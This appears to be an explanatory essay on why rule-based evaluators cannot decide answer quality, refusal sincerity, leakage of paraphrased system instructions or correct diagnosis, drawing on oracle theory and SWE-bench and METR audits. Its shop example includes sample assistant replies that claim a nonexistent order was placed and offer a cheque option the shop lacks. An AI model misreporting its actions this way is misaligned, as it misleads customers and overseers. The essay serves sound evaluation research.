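# What deterministic evaluators cannot decide: answer quality, sincere refusal, paraphrased system instructions and correct diagnosis

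## How AI outputs are checked, and one transcript to check

To evaluate an AI system, someone gives it a question or a job, collects what it does, and applies some procedure to decide whether the result is acceptable. This is easy for a multiple-choice question, where the procedure is to compare the letter the system picked with the one on the answer sheet. But AI systems now also hold conversations, search files, write code and change databases, and their developers may run far more tests after each modification than anyone could read. So developers write rules that a computer applies to the log of each run. These rules can check whether the reply contains a particular string, whether the output fits a required format, or whether the database ends up in the right state.

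Such rules work very well for some properties. It is much less obvious what rule would settle whether an answer is good, whether a refusal is sincere, whether a reworded hint has given away confidential instructions, or whether a diagnosis is correct.

### The parts of an evaluation

The system under test usually includes more than a language model. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an "agent" means evaluating a model and its harness together. The harness is the software that feeds the model its inputs, carries out its tool calls (requests to do something outside the conversation, such as looking up an order) and returns the results. Most deployed systems also have system instructions, which are text that the operating company places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight, to set the model's job and limits.

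The record of a run is everything the evaluator receives about it: messages, tool calls, tool results, and any logged states of files or databases. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, which is the log of what passed back and forth, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. An agent can write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the database contains a reservation. If nobody logged the database, the record contains the agent's claim but no database state to check it against.

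The evaluator takes the record and returns a verdict, which is pass or fail in the simplest case and otherwise a score. The evaluator can be a person or a second language model, which is then called a model judge. A deterministic evaluator is a fixed, explicit rule that always returns the same verdict for the same record.

### Rules as evaluators

Five kinds of rule do most of the work. The examples suppose an assistant that serves the customers of an online shop.

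| Deterministic evaluator | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact match | The reply to "How many days do I have to return this?" equals `30`. |
| Regular expression (a pattern for text) | The reply contains a match for `ORD-[0-9]{6}`, the shop's format for order numbers. |
| Schema check | The output is valid JSON with a numeric field `amount` and a three-letter field `currency`. |
| Comparison of final database state | After the run the refunds table has exactly one new row, for 45 euros. |
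| Rule over the order of tool calls | A call to `verify_identity` comes before any call to `process_refund`. |

Test authors usually combine rules with model judges. Anthropic sketches a support task in which an agent must handle a refund for a frustrated customer. Rules check that the ticket was resolved and the refund processed, and that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than 100, sent a confirmation and took at most ten turns. A model judge assesses whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly.

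Rule-based checks are fast, cost almost nothing to run, and when one fails, an engineer can read the rule to find out why. They are also repeatable, which matters most to teams that change their systems often. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a framework that scores agents by applying rules to their logged tool calls. The same log under the same configuration always gets the same score, so a drop after a model update reflects a change in the agent's behaviour rather than inconsistent grading.

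One of Flynt's cases shows why it helps to know what produced a score. An agent had to find out whether a certain page had appeared on a company's internal wiki on a certain date. It answered, fluently and with citations, that no such page existed. The page did exist, and the log showed that the agent had never opened it. The rules scored the answer 0.000, and anyone can trace that zero to the missing fetch. Two model judges scored the same answer 0.90 and 0.85. The comparison is lopsided, since Flynt gave the judges only the question and the agent's prose, without the log or the right answer. Still, it shows that the failure could not be seen in the prose alone. Flynt states that its framework deliberately excludes failures of style, persuasion, creativity and subjective quality.

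Rules are known to reject good work that takes an unexpected form. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. If a task asks for a script without naming a file path, but the tests assume a particular one, an agent can do the job properly and still fail. In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a simulated flight booking. It failed the test as written but, in Anthropic's view, served the user better than the expected solution would have. For this reason, Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* recommends strict checks, such as whether a coding agent called the test-runner, only for simple tasks with one best solution. Where several approaches are correct, it advises against enforcing a rigid sequence of tool calls.

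Automated grading can also distort the choice of what to test, which is a less visible problem. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, recommends automated grading for its scale and consistency. It also warns that automation creates pressure to test whatever a machine can easily score, and that a convenient proxy may displace what people wanted to measure. It recommends making automation an explicit step in the design and checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. The warning covers both model judges and rules, but the pressure is greater with rules because they can score less.

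### Two meanings of "deterministic"

Calling an evaluator "deterministic" can mean that it is repeatable, so the same input always gives the same output, or that it is explicit, so it follows a rule that a person can read and work through by hand. An exact-match check is both, while a model judge is usually not repeatable and is never explicit.

The first half of that claim may surprise people who have set a model's temperature to 0. A language model produces text piece by piece, assigning probabilities to many candidates for each piece. The temperature parameter controls how much chance enters the choice. At temperature 0 the software takes the most probable candidate, so one would expect identical inputs to produce identical outputs.

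*Leakage-Resistant Evaluation of AI-Generated Database Specifications in Specification-Driven Migration* (Grynets, Fedorchuk and Lyashkevych, 2026) reports a test of three model judges on 494 pairs, each a short piece of database code and a plain-English description of it. Of the descriptions, 380 contained a planted defect. Each judge checked every pair for defects three times at temperature 0. On the 247 pairs held out for the main analysis, the three runs disagreed on 6 pairs for GPT-4o, 3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over all 494 pairs, the counts were 10, 7 and 5.

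These rates are small, between about 0.8 and 2.4 per cent, and a majority vote over three runs changed few verdicts. But if the held-out rates carried over to a suite of a thousand tests, about eight to twenty-four verdicts could change from one run to the next with nothing else different, which is a nuisance if a single failure blocks a release. The rates don't measure how often the judges were wrong, since a judge can repeat the same mistake in all three runs.

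The cause is partly arithmetic. In *RAGAL*, an account of a technical-support assistant at a Romanian government agency, Mușetoiu (2026) found that output varied even at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, and traced this to the way graphics processors add numbers in parallel. Because computers round numbers, the order of addition can change the last digits of a sum, and that tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. The rest of the text may then differ too.

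Mușetoiu responded by splitting the tests. Checks on the fixed parts of the system, such as which documents the search step returned, block a release when they fail. Most checks on the model's text only go into a report. Without the split, he writes, the release gate "flickers". His checks on the model's text were also machine-checkable, such as whether the answer contains a citation or a database query, so the instability came from the assistant and not from the checks. A deterministic evaluator gives the same verdict for the same record, but a second run of the assistant may produce a different record.

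Engineers can restore a judge's repeatability by forcing the additions into a fixed order or, more crudely, by storing each verdict and looking it up next time. Neither method produces a rule that anyone can read. The verdict still comes from billions of numerical weights, and the explanation the judge writes beside it is also generated text, which may not match the computation behind the verdict.

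Mixed designs can blur this distinction. In the database study, a fixed rule marked a description as defective if and only if the judge's validated list of findings was non-empty. Other rules compared each quotation in the findings with the exact input text and rejected any reply that broke the required format. These rules are all deterministic in both senses, but a model produced the findings, so the evaluator as a whole is a model judge.

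### The test oracle problem

Software engineers faced the underlying difficulty long before language models. They call a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour a test oracle, a term William Howden introduced in 1978. In 1982, Elaine Weyuker drew attention in *On Testing Non-testable Programs* to programs that have no usable oracle, because determining the right output is impossible or takes unreasonable effort. People often write such programs, simulations for example, because they don't already know the answer.

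Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, put the idea into a form that fits AI evaluation closely. A test consists of stimuli to the system and observations of it, and observations can include the state of a database or the time a run took as well as the printed output. Write *a* for such a sequence of stimuli and observations. A test oracle *D* is a partial function from sequences to true or false. It is "partial" because for some sequences it may return nothing at all. Beside it stands the ground truth *G*, an imaginary oracle that covers every case and always gives the right answer. Two properties then relate the real oracle to the imaginary one:

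- *D* is sound if *D(a)* implies *G(a)*: whatever the oracle accepts really is acceptable.
- *D* is complete if *G(a)* implies *D(a)*: the oracle accepts everything that is acceptable.

An unsound oracle gives false passes to runs that lack the property. An incomplete one rejects good runs, as the Terminal-Bench tests did when scripts were in the wrong folder. For a program that squares its input, the rule "output equals input times input" is both sound and complete. Barr and colleagues note that an oracle cannot in general be both, and that nobody knows *G* outside the most trivial cases. They also define a probabilistic oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1 instead of true or false. A model judge whose verdict varies fits naturally in this category.

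Testers have several substitutes for *G*. A formal specification, an earlier version of the program, or a known relation between outputs can supply the oracle. For example, a tester who does not know the sine of an angle can still check that the program returns the same value for that angle and for 180 degrees minus it. Detecting a crash requires almost no oracle. When none of these methods applies, testers rely on a person who knows informally what the program should do. Barr and colleagues counted 694 publications on oracles and related topics between 1978 and 2012, and only 56 dealt with this last case, where no automatic oracle is available. This case is the normal one for an assistant that answers in free text, since there is seldom a specification of the right reply and there may be hundreds of right replies.

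### An expired certificate and a refund of 350 euros

Suppose the online shop gives its assistant this system instruction: "Never offer refunds above 200 euros without a manager's approval." A customer writes that checkout keeps failing. The assistant answers that checkout fails because the payment gateway's certificate has expired. The gateway is the service that handles card payments, and its certificate is a file that proves its identity to other computers and expires on a set date. The customer then asks for 350 euros back on an earlier order. The assistant replies, "I can't issue that refund," and explains that "anything beyond a couple of hundred needs someone senior to sign off."

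The record contains the instruction, these messages, and copies of the refunds table from before and after the conversation, but no tool calls.

Four simple rules can check this transcript quickly, and it would pass all of them. A pattern for "can't" or "cannot" finds the refusal. A search of the replies for the text of the instruction finds nothing. The refunds table has no new row, and no call to a refund tool appears.

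A shop manager reading the same conversation might also want to know whether the answer was good. The customer learned a cause for the failed checkout but no way around it, and learned that a senior person could approve the refund but got no offer to ask one. The manager might also want to know whether the refusal was sincere, but the word "can't" would read the same whether the assistant had no means of issuing refunds, had the means but lacked permission, or had some other reason to turn the customer down.

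The explanation that follows shares only one word, "a", with the system instruction. A customer could still guess from it that there is a limit of around 200 euros and that a manager can lift it. Did the assistant reveal its instructions, or only tell a customer how refunds work in this shop?

An expired certificate can stop a checkout, but whether this one had expired is a fact about the server.

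## Why some properties cannot be decided by rules over a record

Two versions of the online shop can produce identical logs even though checkout fails for different reasons. In the first, the payment gateway's certificate expired at midnight. In the second, the certificate is fine, but someone mistyped a setting. Both customers send the same complaint, and both assistants blame the certificate in the same words. The diagnosis is right only in the first shop, but a deterministic evaluator that receives only the record must give both the same verdict.

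### One record, two cases

The argument for this does not depend on certificates. Let a case *c* be a run and all its circumstances, including facts nobody logged. Let *r(c)* be the record that *c* leaves behind, and let *E* be the evaluator.

1. *E* receives the record and nothing else, so its verdict on *c* is *E(r(c))*.
2. Two cases, *a* and *b*, leave the same record, so *r(a)* = *r(b)*.
3. The property holds in *a* and does not hold in *b*.

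It follows that *E(r(a))* = *E(r(b))*. A pass would be wrong for *b*, and a fail would be wrong for *a*. This holds however *E* works, whether it is a string match, a million-line program, a language model, or a person who has only the log. An evaluator can avoid the error by returning no verdict, as the partial oracles of Barr and colleagues may, but then it hasn't decided the property.

Letting the evaluator answer at random does not help either. If it passes this record with probability *p*, it wrongly fails *a* with probability 1 − *p* and wrongly passes *b* with probability *p*. These probabilities add up to 1, so it errs on one of the cases at least half the time. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that can either act or first ask the user a question. If a lookup returns only the first match, an agent may see one reservation whether the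 customer has one or two. If everything else it can read is the same, it is equally likely to act without asking in both situations. Adding a line to the prompt that tells it to be careful changes both probabilities by the same amount.

A property can be decided from a record only if it has the same value in every case that produces that record. If this is true of every record, then in principle a function that maps each record to its value is always right, though it may not be possible to write that function down.

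To test whether rules over a record can decide a property, we can look for a change in the world that would flip the property but leave the record identical. If such a change is possible, the rules cannot decide the property. For example, the record might consist of copies of the refunds table from before and after the conversation. Rules can decide whether the table ended with no new row, because any new row would appear in the later copy. They cannot decide from those copies alone whether a refund row existed at any point, because someone could have added a row and deleted it in between.

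Someone suspicious enough can find a pair for almost anything, for example by supposing that a bug corrupted the later copy. The test therefore needs stated assumptions, such as that the copies are faithful, and only pairs that could occur under those assumptions count. Failing to think of a pair is also weaker evidence than finding one.

The argument doesn't establish how often a rule will be wrong. If *b* happens by accident one time in a thousand, a rule that always passes this record will be right the other 999 times, which may be accurate enough for a dashboard, but the rule cannot detect the case it gets wrong.

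### Was the e-mail delivered?

Suppose the shop's assistant has to e-mail a receipt, and the record contains only its `send_email` call with the customer's address. The message might reach the inbox, or it might bounce an hour later because the mailbox no longer exists. The record is the same either way, so no rule over it can determine whether the e-mail arrived. This is an evidence gap, which means the record lacks the fact needed to decide the property.

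Adding the mail server's reply to the log doesn't establish that the message was delivered. Under the mail standard reproduced in *Reliable Mail Receipt* (Connected: Internet Encyclopedia), a server that answers "250 OK" accepts responsibility for delivering the message or relaying it. If delivery later fails, the server must send a failure notice, but the absence of a notice proves little if the log closes before one could arrive. *SMTP DSN Extension* (Moore, 2003) describes an addition to the mail protocol with separate notices for delivered, failed and relayed messages. With a "delivered" notice in the log, a rule can determine that the message was delivered, to the extent that the server that issued the notice is trusted, but not whether the customer read it.

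Test authors run into the same problem in practice. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), which examines model judges of agents that operate phones, lists "invisible state change" among the reasons judges miss real successes. In these cases, the agent switched the setting or deleted the item, but no screenshot shows it. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes an agent that had to create a routine in a simulated application. The snapshots from before and after looked identical, so a check that expected a difference would have reported failure. But the log of the agent's steps showed that it had succeeded, so an evaluator with both the log and the snapshots could reach the right verdict.

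### Judges with a closed record

A model judge that can use only a fixed packet of text is limited in the same way as a rule. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes such a judge as a function *J(x, C)*, where *x* is the item being evaluated and *C* is the context supplied with it, such as a rubric or a reference answer. The survey identifies two sources of a "closed-world limit". The packet may omit the state of files, databases or web pages that a run affected. It may also omit facts that the judge did not learn in training, such as the current recommended dose of a drug.

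Unlike a pattern, a model judge can use knowledge from outside the record, so it can catch a wrong capital city even when the record does not contain the right one. But that knowledge is the same in both cases of a pair, so the judge cannot use it to determine whether a particular customer's mailbox existed on a particular day.

Some judging set-ups give the judge no way to say that the record is not enough to decide. In a prompt printed in *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges, the judge receives an instruction and the log of an agent's steps and must answer TRUE or FALSE. *trajectory-judge* (2026) addresses this problem for a judge that sees only a customer-support agent's goal and final answer. The judge is told to report a fault only when the answer itself gives a reason to, because being unable to verify something is not evidence against it. Its false-alarm rate was still 0.330.

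You et al. favour judges that fetch missing information by rereading files, querying the database or running the code again. This is a good remedy, and it does not contradict the same-record argument, because whatever the judge fetches becomes part of its record and the test then applies to the larger record.

### Mason and Anand's two theorems

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) build a formal theory on the same kind of pair. Their example is the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" An honest model reports the conclusion in world A, where the study exists, and declines to answer in world B, where it does not.

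The paper's first theorem concerns a model that is given only the question. The model counts as honest if it does the right thing with probability at least 1 − *ε* in each world. Because the question is the same in both worlds, the model answers and declines with the same probabilities in both. Honesty requires it to give the correct answer in A with probability at least 1 − *ε* and to decline in B with probability at least 1 − *ε*. These probabilities add up to at least 2(1 − *ε*), which exceeds 1 whenever *ε* is below one half, so no honest model exists for those values of *ε*.

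In the other theorem, the model has access to documents, so it could in principle behave differently in the two worlds. But the supervisor that rewards it in training can do only a limited amount of checking. If a plausible answer would take too much checking to verify in either world, the supervisor observes the same thing in both and assigns the same reward, so the model has no reason to learn the difference. A lemma adds that stacking judges doesn't help if each one receives only the output of the judge before it. The lemma doesn't apply to a later judge that goes back to the original evidence.

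Mason and Anand verified the core of these proofs by computer, but they call the results conditional. The theorem about supervisors assumes that the two observations are identical, and a proof checker cannot establish how often that is true of real answers. Their measurements suggest that text often contains some evidence of fabrication. Response length alone separated made-up answers from sound ones with an AUC of 0.63. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen fabrication scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound answer, so 0.5 is guessing.) So the theorems rule out a guarantee from text alone, but they don't rule out a detector that is right more often than not.

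### A deadline in any wording

Suppose a customer's parcel arrived on 1 March, the shop accepts returns for 30 days, and an evaluator must decide whether the assistant's reply states the deadline, 31 March, in any wording. This property passes the same-record test because the record contains the delivery date, the policy and the whole conversation, and anyone who can read it can tell whether the reply states the deadline.

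A first rule searches for `31 March`. It misses "March 31st", "the last day of the month" and "thirty days from when it arrived". More patterns can cover those phrasings, but a customer may also ask, "So I have until the 31st?" and the assistant may reply, "Yes." That reply states the deadline, but a pattern that accepts "yes" would be wrong in nearly every other conversation. The original pattern also passes "31 March is when our sale starts" and "I'm afraid it's no longer 31 March", though neither gives that date as the deadline.

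In an interpretation gap, the fact is in the record but the rule cannot recognise it. The author has to write the rule in advance as a list of patterns and conditions short enough to maintain, but people can state the same fact in an open-ended number of ways. The same string can also state the fact in one context and not in another, so adding patterns to catch missed cases also creates false passes. In the terms of Barr and colleagues, the rule remains incomplete or becomes unsound, and often both.

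This argument is about which rules are practical to write, and it doesn't prove that no rule could decide these properties. It rests on how people use language and how much time test authors have. Patterns can take in a little context. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) point out in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that a simple pattern can require a given word to occur without a second given word right after it. That would handle some negations, but not a "Yes" whose meaning depends on the question before it.

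Mason and Anand put 200 questions to four models, half of them answerable and half about things like invented people and fictional diseases, and then had to label the 800 responses. Their first evaluator looked for expected substrings and typical refusal phrases, and was 68.8 per cent accurate. Among other things, it did not count "not a real syndrome" as a denial, and it could not handle responses that hedged and then gave an invented answer.

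They replaced it with a mixed procedure that used programmed matching for facts with a clear answer and a small language model for the rest. Mason himself reviewed a random sample of 80 responses without seeing the new labels, and his judgements matched them on 75. With a sample this small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 86 to 97 per cent. The two figures were also measured differently, but the improvement looks too large to be an artefact.

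Mason and Anand present the 68.8 per cent as the kind of failure their theorem predicts, but that seems wrong, at least for the denials. The theorem is about evidence that never reaches the supervisor. The words "not a real syndrome" were in the text the substring matcher checked, but it couldn't interpret them. A better evaluator could get them right from the same text.

### The lookup table

One possible objection is that if replies have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, so a table listing the correct verdict for each would be a deterministic evaluator.

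This is correct, and it is why the interpretation gap is not a limit of computability. Amer and colleagues prove a closely related result for guardrails: whenever outputs have a maximum length, some program blocks every forbidden output and no others. They also show that if no algorithm can decide a policy over texts of unlimited length, no general procedure can take a length limit and produce the right program for it.

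With the deadline, the problem is more practical. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10^400 strings of 100 words, and the table would need an entry for each reply combined with each conversation that could precede it. Someone would also have to understand the texts to fill in the verdicts, so the table would only store that person's semantic judgements. Such a table can be useful on a small scale, for example to rescore a fixed set of replies that people have already labelled, but it cannot be used to judge a new reply.

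A table does nothing for the e-mail. Its row for "send command logged, nothing further" has space for one verdict and would need two.

### The frozen judge

A language model judge also gives the same verdict on the same record every time if its weights and the order of its additions are fixed. Making the judge deterministic in this way does not remove the difficulty of deciding properties such as answer quality.

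The objection is right that determinism is not the obstacle. Some fixed functions recognise "Yes" as a statement of the deadline, and a frozen model may well be one of them, though it is still not an explicit rule. It may cross the interpretation gap, but it will make errors that someone has to measure. It cannot cross the evidence gap, because the same-record argument applies to every function of the record. Amer and colleagues similarly argue that a guardrail that is itself a language model faces the same limit as any other guardrail.

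### Logging more

The most practical objection is that engineers can always log more. An evidence gap is specific to a particular record, and one extra field often closes it, as the delivery notice did for the e-mail. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a set of test environments for agents that use desktop software, an agent may, for example, type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells. The mistake is hard to spot in a screenshot, but a programmed check that reads the application's exact state finds it at once.

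*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the limits of evaluation, states that a new channel of observation helps only if it distinguishes two situations that looked alike through all the existing ones. Recording the same `send_email` call in three log files doesn't help, because each file contains the same fact.

A record can also easily omit something that matters. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that a check accepted two end states as matching, but the same further request to the software then gave different results because the check had left out the state of the random-number generator. Mason and Anand added a signal from inside the model, the entropy of each word choice, which measures how undecided the model was. This raised the AUC to 0.757, but the signal was reversed for citations, because the models were less undecided when inventing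 references than when recalling real ones. Some facts are not available to log when the run ends, such as a disease that only a later test will identify.

Model judges can also fail to use additional evidence. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied judges on runs where an agent appeared to have succeeded but had not. Giving one judge, Claude Sonnet, the full task specification moved its score from 0.640 to 0.632 on the same AUC scale. In other runs, the agent made only requests that read data, although the task was to change something. Explicitly reminding GPT-4o that such runs cannot succeed raised its score from 0.394 to 0.537, barely better than guessing. These are older models, and current ones may do better. But a simple rule that checks for at least one data-changing request would catch every such run, so the necessary evidence was in the record.

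### Rice's theorem, and why it is only an analogy

People who argue that rules can't capture meaning sometimes cite Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory from *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953). In terms of programs, the theorem is that no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always decide whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

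Suppose an algorithm could determine, for any program, whether it squares every number. For any program *q* and input *i*, we can write a new program that first runs *q* on *i* and then squares its own input. The new program squares every number exactly when *q* finishes on *i*. The algorithm could therefore also be used to determine whether any given program finishes on a given input, but Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that.

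By contrast, the simple rule "output equals input times input" can settle whether a single run squared its input correctly. Rice's theorem concerns the behaviour of arbitrary programs over all inputs, while an evaluator receives a finite record of one run. The theorem also assumes that the program's full text is available, so it does not address missing evidence. It applies directly to AI outputs only when the output is itself a program and the question is what that program would ever do. Even then, as Amer and colleagues note, the question becomes decidable if every program must halt within a number of steps that can be calculated from its text.

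In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) stretches Rice's theorem further, concluding from it that no content filter can determine in general whether an arbitrary output violates a constraint on meaning. The paper comes from a company that advocates a particular architecture for governing AI. Later in the paper, McCann acknowledges that filters check outputs one at a time, and argues instead that they fail because nobody can formally specify properties such as "harmful" over natural language and no finite set of rules covers the violations. This second argument describes the interpretation gap, and it needs evidence separate from the theorem. Amer and colleagues are stricter about invoking the theorem. They write that the word "deception" is not enough, because one must first specify the property and the class of computations.

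The analogy has some value. Rice remarked that special methods will exist for particular functions even though no general method does, and something similar is true of rules over records. For example, a rule may be useless for detecting a deadline that could be worded in any way, but work perfectly on a form with a date field.

### Where the four properties fall

Answer quality falls mostly into the interpretation gap, but it also has an evidence gap when it depends on a fact or need that nobody logged. A refusal's sincerity has an evidence gap because a system that cannot comply and one that will not can write the same words. It also has an interpretation gap when a rule must first recognise that the reply is a refusal. Whether a paraphrase reveals the system instructions falls into the interpretation gap, since the record contains both the instructions and the reply. Whether a diagnosis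 is correct has an evidence gap until the real fault or disease enters the record. After that, it has an interpretation gap if the diagnosis is in free text.

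## Whether an answer is good

An answer is good if it meets the asker's needs, but people often don't state all of them. *RubricBench* (2026), a benchmark of grading criteria, gives the example of a "walking tour for the elderly", which needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the request mentions neither.

Test authors tend to check properties that are easier to measure than fitness, such as whether the answer is factually correct, follows a format, agrees with a reference answer or pleases a group of raters. These properties usually accompany quality, but a bad answer can have any of them.

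### One question and five replies

A customer of the online shop writes, "Checkout keeps rejecting my card, and I need the parcel by Friday. What should I do?" The payment gateway's certificate has expired, and nobody can replace it before tomorrow. Bank transfers still work, and an order paid that way before noon will arrive on Friday. One brand of card also works, but this customer doesn't have it.

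The test requires the reply to be exactly one sentence. Its reference answer, left over from a shorter outage last year, is "Your card will work again within the hour." Raters see only the conversation and pick the reply they like best.

| Reply | The only property it has |
|---|---|
| "Certificates prove a computer's identity. They can expire." | Factually correct |
| "You can pay us by cheque." (The shop takes no cheques.) | Follows the format |
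| "Don't worry. Your card will work again within the hour." | Agrees with the reference |
| "I'm so sorry about this! I've placed the order for you, and it will arrive on Friday." (There is no such order.) | Preferred by the raters |
| "No cards are working today. Pay by bank transfer before noon and you'll have it on Friday." | Good |

Few real tests have all these flaws at once, but each flaw is common. Reference answers go out of date, and raters often can't see the orders table.

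The last reply is the hardest case. Its first sentence is false, since one brand of card works, but a customer who follows the advice still gets the parcel in time. The mistake is harmless only because this customer doesn't own that brand of card. The same reply to the same message would have served a customer who did own one less well. If the record doesn't show which cards a customer has, it lacks the evidence needed to judge this part of the answer's quality.

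### Matching words

Exact match suits questions with one short answer, such as how many days the shop allows for returns. The software usually ignores capital letters and punctuation, but "thirty" still fails if the expected answer is `30`.

Word-overlap scores give partial credit. A common one uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference has *m* words, then:

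recall = length of LCS(reference, answer) / *m*

Take the four-word reference "the certificate has expired", and suppose that it is true.

| Answer | Longest common subsequence | Recall | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the certificate has not expired" | the certificate has expired | 4/4 | No |
| "its validity period ended yesterday" | (none) | 0/4 | Yes |

The false answer gets full marks because the formula doesn't penalise its one extra word, "not". Dividing by the length of the answer instead would penalise it, but the false answer would still score 4/5 and the true one 0/5.

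A test author could add the second answer as another reference and count whichever match is better. The true answer would then score 5/5, but the false answer "its validity period has not ended" would score 4/5 because it shares four words in order with the new reference. As with the patterns for the return deadline, each addition also lets false sentences through.

Researchers knew about this weakness before today's language models. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016), Liu, Lowe and colleagues compared overlap scores with human ratings of conversational replies. The scores correlated very weakly with the ratings for Twitter conversations and not at all for Ubuntu technical-support chats.

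### Running the code

Software tests largely avoid the problem of wording because they run the code and check what it does. If a deterministic evaluator can reliably measure the quality of any open-ended work, it should be able to do so for code.

The best-known example is SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problem reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the project's code from before the repair, and must change the code to fix the problem. Hidden tests then check that the problem is fixed and that other functions still work. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each task in a sample of 1,699, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

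OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4 per cent of the tasks had tests or descriptions so flawed that the tasks were extremely difficult or impossible to pass. In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests enforced implementation details that a correct patch did not need. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for functions that the description never mentioned.

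One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working patch that uses any other name fails before its behavior is tested. Another task describes one fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three, so a patch that correctly fixes only the described fault fails.

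OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, and broken tests are one reason for failing, so the 59.4 per cent is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 flawed tasks, which is 16 per cent of the full 500 if all the others are sound. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, had estimated that between 5 and 10 per cent of the tasks were flawed.

Tests that require unstated details can also reward a model for having seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. For one task, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not call for. The model wrote in its reasoning that this parameter had been added around a certain version of the software, which suggests that it remembered the published change.

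OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of these broken, while engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, and it has withdrawn its recommendation. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they could not find flaws that the filter missed.

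The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile reached 80.3 per cent. If about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, the model with that score must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 10 per cent of the benchmark. It may have passed some by guessing or remembering hidden details, and others because the tests check too little and accept an incomplete fix. The engineers gave inadequate tests as the most common problem for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 per cent in the agents' review.

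### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

False passes are harder to notice than rejected good work because there is no failure to investigate. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual check of 251 patches from an early GPT-4 system, which found that 12.75 per cent were wrong but passed the tests. Even a correct patch can have faults that the tests don't measure. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) lists duplicated logic, fragile assumptions and poor error handling among these faults.

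A project's maintainers decide whether to merge a patch into the official code, and their decision reflects what the project needs more closely than a test result does. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks as they would in their ordinary work. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR did not tell the reviewers where any patch came from.

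That precaution matters because knowing who wrote a change may affect how developers rate it. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), developers rated how willing they would be to accept changes that had passed automated checks without further explanation. For changes that only reorganise code, 146 respondents rated an AI-written change lower than a human-written one, and 21 rated it higher. METR's reviewers could still have guessed the source from the style, or recognised a human patch from the project's history.

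METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that their projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore treated 68 per cent as a perfect score, so a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50 per cent. After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half the patches that passed the tests.

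The baseline comes from 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54 to 80 per cent, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Without the adjustment the gap was 34.9 points, but that figure counts the maintainers' ordinary strictness against the models. The adjusted gap also varied by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its large gap may partly reflect that person's standards. But a gap appeared in all three projects, so it probably doesn't come from a single harsh reviewer.

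Maintainers rejected some patches because the code was verbose or didn't follow the project's conventions. They rejected others because they found that the patch broke other code or didn't solve the reported problem, even though it had passed every test.

The difference can change how capable a model appears. METR estimated the length of task that each model completes half the time, measuring length by how long a person would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the test results and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, METR is more confident that there is a large gap than it is in the exact figures.

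METR doesn't conclude that the models were unable to produce mergeable work. The models had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise a patch after comments, and better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. Newer models may also do better.

METR's results need not conflict with OpenAI's audits, because METR asked whether particular failed patches were valid, while OpenAI asked whether a task's tests could reject a valid patch. METR's maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests and found valid patches for only one of 27 tasks, though the patches were not chosen at random. A task's tests can reject a valid patch even if most of the patches that fail them are wrong.

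A merge is also an imperfect measure of quality. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 659,501 proposed changes in which an author's history with the project and social ties to its maintainers raised acceptance more than including tests did. A person's decision to merge code can therefore depend on factors unrelated to whether the code is fit for use.

### Different answers that are all adequate

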